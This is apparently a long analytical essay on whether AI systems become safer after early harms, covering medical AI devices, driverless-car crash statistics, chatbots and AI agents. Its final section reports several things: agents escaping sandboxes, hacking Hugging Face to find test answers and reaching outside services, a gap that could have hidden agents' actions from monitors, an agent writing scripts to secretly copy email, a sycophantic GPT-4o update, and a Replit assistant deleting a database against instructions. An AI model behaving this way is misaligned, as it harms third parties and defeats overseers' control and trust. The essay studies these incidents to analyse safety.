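The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Many analyse scans, for example by marking a possible tumour for a radiologist to examine. Most of the authorised devices reached the market as the Therac-25 did, after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. This often makes sense for a stable design, but it is less reassuring when a company adds AI, just as the Therac-20's good record was a poor guide to the Therac-25's safety.

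Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined recalls of these devices in a short paper in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Of the 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

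The growing-pains argument predicts early recalls, since users find the frequent faults first, but early recalls could also mean that manufacturers release devices before testing them properly. A recall doesn't necessarily mean that the AI was at fault, because a scanner with AI also has ordinary software, cables and a power supply. Only about 6% of the devices (60 of 950) have been recalled, but faults in a device that few hospitals use have had little chance to appear.

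In February 2026 Reuters reported on a more troubling case, the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to the system in 2021. In the three years before that, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured. Two of them had strokes after surgeons damaged an artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, said there was no credible evidence of a causal link.

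On these figures, reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have hardly changed, but Reuters had no count of operations to check this. A surgeon can also injure an artery when the navigation system is working perfectly. Publicity and lawsuits can increase the number of reports, and the FDA warns that it doesn't verify them and that they may be incomplete.

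If investigators knew how many operations surgeons had performed with each version of the software, they could compare accident rates before and after the change, ideally for the same surgeons and the same kinds of operation. For a single injury, they would want to know whether the screen showed the instrument in the wrong position, and whether the AI had caused the error.

Unverified reports are still useful for deciding what to investigate. Hager took the Therac-25 out of service without knowing its accident rate. He had only two patients with similar injuries and an operator who remembered what she had typed. He established the cause by reproducing the failure. To do the same for TruDi, an investigator would need the scans and instrument readings from the operation and the exact version of the software the surgeon used.

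## Driverless cars

Nobody could say whether the TruDi system had become more dangerous, because nobody had counted the operations. For driverless cars, the equivalent count is miles driven, which Waymo publishes for its taxis. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its taxis run with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, crashes involving two rivals, Uber and Cruise, reduced public confidence enough to shut down their programmes.

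### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The software then failed in several steps:

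1. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road away from a crossing.
2. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.
3. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited a full second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms had been making its cars brake for no reason.
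4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded a warning and began to slow down gently.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. The only safeguard left was the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at her phone. The board gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, since the company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked whether drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

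Like the makers of the Therac-25, Uber had removed an independent safeguard and relied on new software. It also relied on a bored person to react within seconds, much as Boeing relied on pilots. Engineers could have recognized that both choices were unwise without anyone dying. Uber made its testing safer afterwards, but sold the driverless-car business in December 2020.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

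On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, which would have been sensible after a minor bump. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

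Cruise told journalists and officials about the hit-and-run driver but not about the dragging. Its employees played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators and left regulators to notice the dragging themselves. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a bad internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

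Cruise's other crashes suggest that the dragging was more than bad luck. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars up to 2024 that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Cruise claimed about five million driverless miles by autumn 2023. If that is right, Cruise had about eight such crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 1.3. The comparison is rough, because Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where crashes are frequent, and never published full mileage data.

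### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
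| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 predicted by its human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For serious-injury crashes it is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three. Both intervals assume that the benchmark is correct.

Building that benchmark is difficult because companies must report many minor bumps that human drivers would ignore. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. But in about two fifths of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

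Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. To estimate the human crash rate, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. It also raises the human injury rate, because American drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

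Waymo's own researchers, including Kristofer Kusano and John Scanlon, developed most of this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. The reinsurer Swiss Re has also studied insurance claims, in collaboration with Waymo. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

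Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, covering every company, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They did not use Waymo's benchmark. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer injury crashes (68% to 89%).

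Even this study relies on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows why the wording of such descriptions could matter. Jang used an AI model to classify crashes from company reports. In 26 of them, the recorded damage showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang therefore used the recorded damage instead when analysing rear-end crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was still far less likely than a human-driven one to be the car that ran into the other.

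The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, and their figures imply about 76% fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap between 90% and 76% probably arises because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where it drives.

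Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

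*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it carries passengers, and the reduction would be nearer 64%. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without passengers, so this measure is fairer for comparing Waymo with private cars than with taxis.

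Waymo is therefore almost certainly safer than the average human driver on the streets where it operates, although the exact margin is uncertain. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that average a "way too low" bar, since it includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents today, but a poor standard for how safe a driverless car should be.

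### Low from the start

If Waymo had followed the growing-pains pattern, its early driverless cars would have crashed often and later ones much less. Its published figures show hardly any change in the injury rate relative to human drivers:

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 80% | Not reported |
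| December 2025 | 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% | 95% |

The first figure comes from the published version of a study for which Waymo (2023) had announced 85%. It rests on a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, which works out at only three crashes (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). The rise to 0.67 since then could easily be due to chance or to driving in busier places.

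The totals are cumulative, which can hide recent progress. But Waymo drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026, so if its crash rate had halved in those months, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, but this comparison is based on only 14 crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a crash rate for each software version, saying that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to compare. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether a particular update made the cars safer.

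Waymo seems to have done most of its learning before it removed the driver. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, its cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained safety drivers in 2019 alone, but only 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. A safety driver can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone, and engineers can still learn from it. Herzberg's death shows that this works only if the driver is paying attention.

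### School buses, floods and roadworks

A low average can still hide a fault that every car in the fleet shares. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that Waymos kept driving past its stopped buses. By late November it had counted 19 cases, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported more cases afterwards.

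None of these cars hit a child, so the violations don't appear in Waymo's injury rate. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, but the police can fine one driver without correcting all the others. When Waymo's update didn't work, the whole fleet still had the fault, just as Toyota's hybrids still had theirs after two recalls.

Waymo has also had recalls over flooded roads and construction zones. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it worked on how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so in that city at least, the company acted before anyone was hurt. Floods and roadworks are rare on any given mile, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters them often. Each new city or kind of road also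 brings conditions that differ from those in which Waymo earned its record.

### Tesla's missing denominators

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It must report crashes to NHTSA, but it has kept its descriptions of them out of the public files by claiming confidentiality. Without those descriptions, outsiders can't separate trivial bumps from real crashes or see which car hit the other, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to publish mileage. A service that still has people on board to intervene also isn't comparable with one that doesn't.

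Tesla has far more data on driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise. According to its published figures, its cars travel several times as far between crashes with these features on as the average American car. The comparison is misleading because people have used the features mostly in newer cars and on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The human driver also prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused.

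In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. It opened another investigation into whether Tesla's recall of two million cars had worked, because crashes had continued. Even so, the available data can't show whether Tesla's software makes driving safer or more dangerous overall.

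### Why deaths are hard to judge

Human drivers also kill people too rarely for a test fleet to provide a quick comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound for software, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse takes

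3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, demonstrating the difference would take about 11 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, and people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either crash, but its figures include crashes regardless of fault.

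A fair comparison has to count human drivers' crashes in the same way. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's total of two is encouraging, but if its cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

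That could change fairly soon. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for detecting a small safety advantage, and a large one takes far fewer miles to detect. If Waymo prevents 80% of fatal crashes, about 450 million miles would probably be enough to show it, and at its current pace Waymo would reach that in 2027.

### RAND's case for going early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures. In nearly all of them, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and over several decades the difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

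Slightly safer cars save few lives by themselves. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving for ten years, those cars prevent 40,000 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4,000 deaths. In RAND's model, an early start saves many more lives later, because RAND assumes that cars improve through use on the road, so very safe cars become common sooner.

RAND's argument is a respectable version of the growing-pains argument, in which driverless cars save more lives than they take even at the start. But if a company can learn as much from supervised tests and simulation as from customers, waiting leads to far fewer deaths than RAND estimated. Waymo's record suggests that a company can make most of the safety improvements before it removes the human driver.

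Philip Koopman, the software-safety specialist who criticised Toyota's throttle code, has long objected to treating a better average safety record as sufficient. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a company could reduce total deaths while shifting risk on to particular groups, such as pedestrians. He also thinks that a computer driver should have the same duty of care as a human one, so a company shouldn't be able to excuse a reckless manoeuvre with its fleet's statistics, just as a person who runs a red light can't excuse it by pointing to years of good driving. More recently, Infobae reported his complaint that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

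Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, so the risk doesn't seem to have shifted to pedestrians and cyclists. Teoh and colleagues had only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes in their data, too few to confirm this. Koopman's point about duty of care holds regardless of the statistics, because a family whose child is hit by a car that ignored a school bus has a fair complaint even if the fleet has prevented a thousand other injuries.

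RAND's two studies, read together, point to another problem. If it takes 11 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer, no company can know before release that its car is 10% safer. A car that is 10% more dangerous would look much the same, and in the example above it would cause 4,000 more deaths instead of preventing 4,000.

RAND's defenders can answer that a fleet large enough to do that much harm would soon reveal it. Cars doing a tenth of American driving would cover 11 billion miles in about twelve days. A company can also expand in stages, using the record of a small fleet to justify a somewhat larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that the safety researcher Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". They consider it inevitable and have proposed a way to limit the risk at each stage. This is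 a good answer if companies report honestly and stop expanding when the results are bad, but Cruise did neither until regulators intervened.

### Caution by one company

The evidence fits caution by one company and failure by others better than it fits the claim that driverless cars became safe through early casualties. Waymo's driverless cars have had a low injury rate since the earliest available figures, even as their use has grown nearly fortyfold. Waymo's engineers did learn from the cars' mistakes, but mostly while someone was in the car to correct them. Uber and Cruise left the business instead of becoming safe after early harms, so judging driverless cars by Waymo alone omits those failures.

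Waymo probably learned from its rivals' crashes, and the crash reports that regulators have required from companies since 2021 have probably helped too. A defender of the growing-pains argument could cite both. But Waymo was already testing cautiously before Herzberg died, and her death revealed weaknesses in how Uber worked more than anything new about driving software.

Regulators had trouble telling the careful company from the careless one. On 10 August 2023, California's utilities commission voted to let both Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

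## Chatbots and AI agents

Outsiders can judge how safe Waymo's taxis are because the company publishes how far they drive. Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as agents and chatbots like ChatGPT, rarely publish anything comparable. Most public discussion of whether these systems are becoming safer therefore relies on counts of incidents.

### Counts without exposure

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near misses involving AI, mostly from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index used it to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in news articles, so its count also depends on how much journalists write about AI.

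These counts can rise while AI becomes safer to use. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024, according to OpenAI. The database's incidents rose 56%, but incidents per weekly ChatGPT user fell by nearly half. This rate is also a poor measure of safety, because the database includes incidents involving deepfakes, facial recognition and driverless cars, which have little to do with how many people use ChatGPT.

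Pan and colleagues show how much exposure matters with records of self-driving tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, when a car left self-driving mode:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |
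| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate. Even a rate can mislead if it measures the wrong event. Disengagements don't include dangers that neither the driver nor the car noticed. Cruise's rate fell by about four fifths over the two years, an apparently excellent improvement in reliability, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street.

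### Failure rates that developers report

Developers' own tests do have a known exposure, which is the number of test questions. In one OpenAI test, models answer questions about public figures. OpenAI reported that o1 made things up in 16% of cases, while the newer o3 and o4-mini did so in 33% and 48%. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error on questions resembling ordinary use. This test differed from the one used for o3 and o4-mini, so the two sets of results don't form a single trend. OpenAI reported both sets itself, and a company that writes its own tests can also choose which results to publish. But OpenAI did publish the bad results for o3 and o4-mini, which show that a newer model can be less reliable than the one before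 it.

### Have agents become more reliable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently measured the reliability of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The first had 165 general tasks that required browsing the web and working with files. In the second, agents worked at a simulated airline service desk, where they could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, which meant an agent could confidently give the right answer and be marked wrong.

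Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

To measure consistency, they took the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p, and calculated

(2p − 1)².

Consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their work. The first completes the same eight tasks out of ten every time, so its consistency is 1. The second completes every task four times out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A manager can keep the first agent away from the two tasks it can't do. The second might fail at any task, and it has only a 33% chance of completing the same task five times in a row.

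Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. They worked well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average, but on the general tasks it became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

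The small overall gain is partly due to how the researchers built the score. Most models already handled the broken tools well, so that part of the score had little room to rise. Consistency also includes whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. But an airline passenger would care whether the same request succeeds twice, and the models also did poorly on that narrower measure.

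Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. At the airline desk, they counted how often agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of the rules. The newest models broke these rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. This is some of the best evidence that general-purpose AI is becoming safer, because the researchers gave every model the same tasks.

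The test is also small, with 26 tasks and five attempts at each, or 130 attempts in all. If an agent made all 130 without a serious violation, the 3/n rule would let us be 95% confident only that it commits one in fewer than about one in 43 attempts. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 requests a day could still have about 230 serious violations daily. The real upper limit is higher, because five attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. Another AI model also judged whether the agents had broken the rules, and it may have made mistakes.

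The harm an agent does depends on both its reliability and how people use it. Programmers can work with an unreliable coding assistant because they check its work before using it. Without that check, the same failure rate causes more damage. For example, an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Businesses that let agents act without review are removing a safeguard, much as AECL did when it left the interlocks off the Therac-25. Accidents could therefore become more frequent even as the agents improve.

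### When the repair is retraining

The assumption that each fix removes one fault and adds none is especially weak for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Developers usually can't find which numbers produced a bad answer, so they train the model to avoid similar answers, which may change how it behaves elsewhere.

To check whether retraining worked as Pan and colleagues propose, a developer would define in advance what counts as a failure, record each version's use in hours of work or actions taken, and compare the failure rates of the old and new versions.

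The developer also has to retest when something around the model changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a maintenance assistant searches a library of manuals, someone adds an outdated procedure, and the assistant presents it as current. A technician who follows the instructions may damage a machine, although each part of the system worked roughly as its designers intended. Earlier tests wouldn't have revealed the problem because the outdated procedure wasn't in the library yet.

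Retraining can make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked useful. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the version anyway. The company later promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

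Users' ratings were a bad way to detect this failure because people can enjoy a conversation that harms them, and a flattered user may well press thumbs-up. As with the A320 software reversal, OpenAI's withdrawal was quick because an earlier version was still available to restore.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A developer that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose business, so commercial pressure can discourage this kind of repair.

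### Suicides and delusions

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI added protections for teenagers, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others.

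Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These accounts don't contradict each other, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides or severe delusions.

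OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had a similar weakness, because its timing error grew the longer it stayed on. Tests made up of short conversations are therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards will work for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for months.

In September 2025 the company added parental controls. It also worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain GPT-5, and in October it published its own test results:

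| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, retrained GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

Unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 60%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so ordinary users should see a lower rate of bad answers. But the company set the standard, trained the model to meet it and graded the result with an automated test. The figures show that retraining changed the chatbot's behaviour, but they don't measure how many people it helped.

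Lawsuits also can't show whether ChatGPT increases or reduces suicides overall. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so roughly 72,000 of those users would be expected to die by suicide each year if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would be about 720 deaths a year. Nobody could detect this from a few dozen lawsuits, and people whom a chatbot has talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

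OpenAI could learn more about whether its safeguards work by introducing them in some places before others. Researchers could then compare emergency calls or hospital admissions between those places, much as economists compared road deaths to study seat-belt laws. They would probably detect only a large effect, but the comparison would still be better evidence than the company's test scores.

### The attack on Hugging Face

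The best-known accident with AI agents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

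OpenAI had reasons to be more careful, as its research models were already finding ways around restrictions on communication. OpenAI wrote in August that a message board had emerged during training in May and June, although it had not allowed agents to contact each other in many of the training environments. One of the models it was training at the time later drove the attack. The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

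In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company ran smaller experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards included closer monitoring and stricter isolation, and that OpenAI said they had come at great cost. The large run restarted on 28 August.

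### The escape of 20 September

Just over three weeks later, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. During training, while trying to identify the author of a blog post, it reached a public chatbot outside its closed environment. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other agents had reached outside services in a similar way. OpenAI's monitoring had underestimated the seriousness of some of these cases. In some, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers took this as a sign that it had not got out.

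The August safeguards therefore didn't prevent the next escape, but they may have made it less serious. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity from the July attack only on 19 July, about ten days after the agents' first recorded actions. In September, its monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detection was much faster, although an agent that contacts a chatbot is less alarming than one that breaks into another company.

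OpenAI was much slower to act on the alert, and the training run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures, so improving one component doesn't make the system safe. The September escape supports their argument, because the alarm and the reviewer were both prompt but nothing ensured that the run would stop.

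On 25 September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its most capable models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so it evidently didn't think one more round of repairs would fix the problem.

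### What the second pause achieved

During the pause, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the September escape. It also had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

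This was a better way to learn than the July attack, because engineers found the flaws before any outsider was harmed. But an agent looking for a way out behaves more like an attacker than an ordinary user, and may keep trying until it finds a rare fault. A more capable agent may find a flaw that earlier ones missed, so a successful test with today's agents is weak evidence about next year's.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, had also found weaknesses during a review earlier in the year, which they reported on 22 October. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

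Even if no agent had escaped between 1 October and late November, that would prove little. The July attack and the September escape were about ten weeks apart. If serious escapes continued at that average rate, there would still be a 45% chance of no escape in eight weeks. Some incidents also take a long time to become known. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September.

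On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure introduced a new danger, as investigators suspect the A320's L104 update did.

### How many incidents?

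Other companies have had similar accidents. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case of its models entering outside systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

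OpenAI has begun publishing reports under a new disclosure system. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first six incidents reported under it in September. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California accused the company of testing dangerous systems without proper safeguards and misleading the public about them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

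The number of incidents depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI had made public by mid-November, according to California | 27 |
| Losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state, according to California | More than 80 |
| Organisations that OpenAI had told about unauthorised activity by late October | More than 100 |
| Security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating in September | Tens of thousands |

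The last figure comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. None of these numbers is a rate or separates minor incidents from serious ones. The totals will probably rise as companies search old records and disclose more, even if agents are becoming safer. A rule that punished companies for high totals alone would discourage them from searching their records.

### Altman's defence

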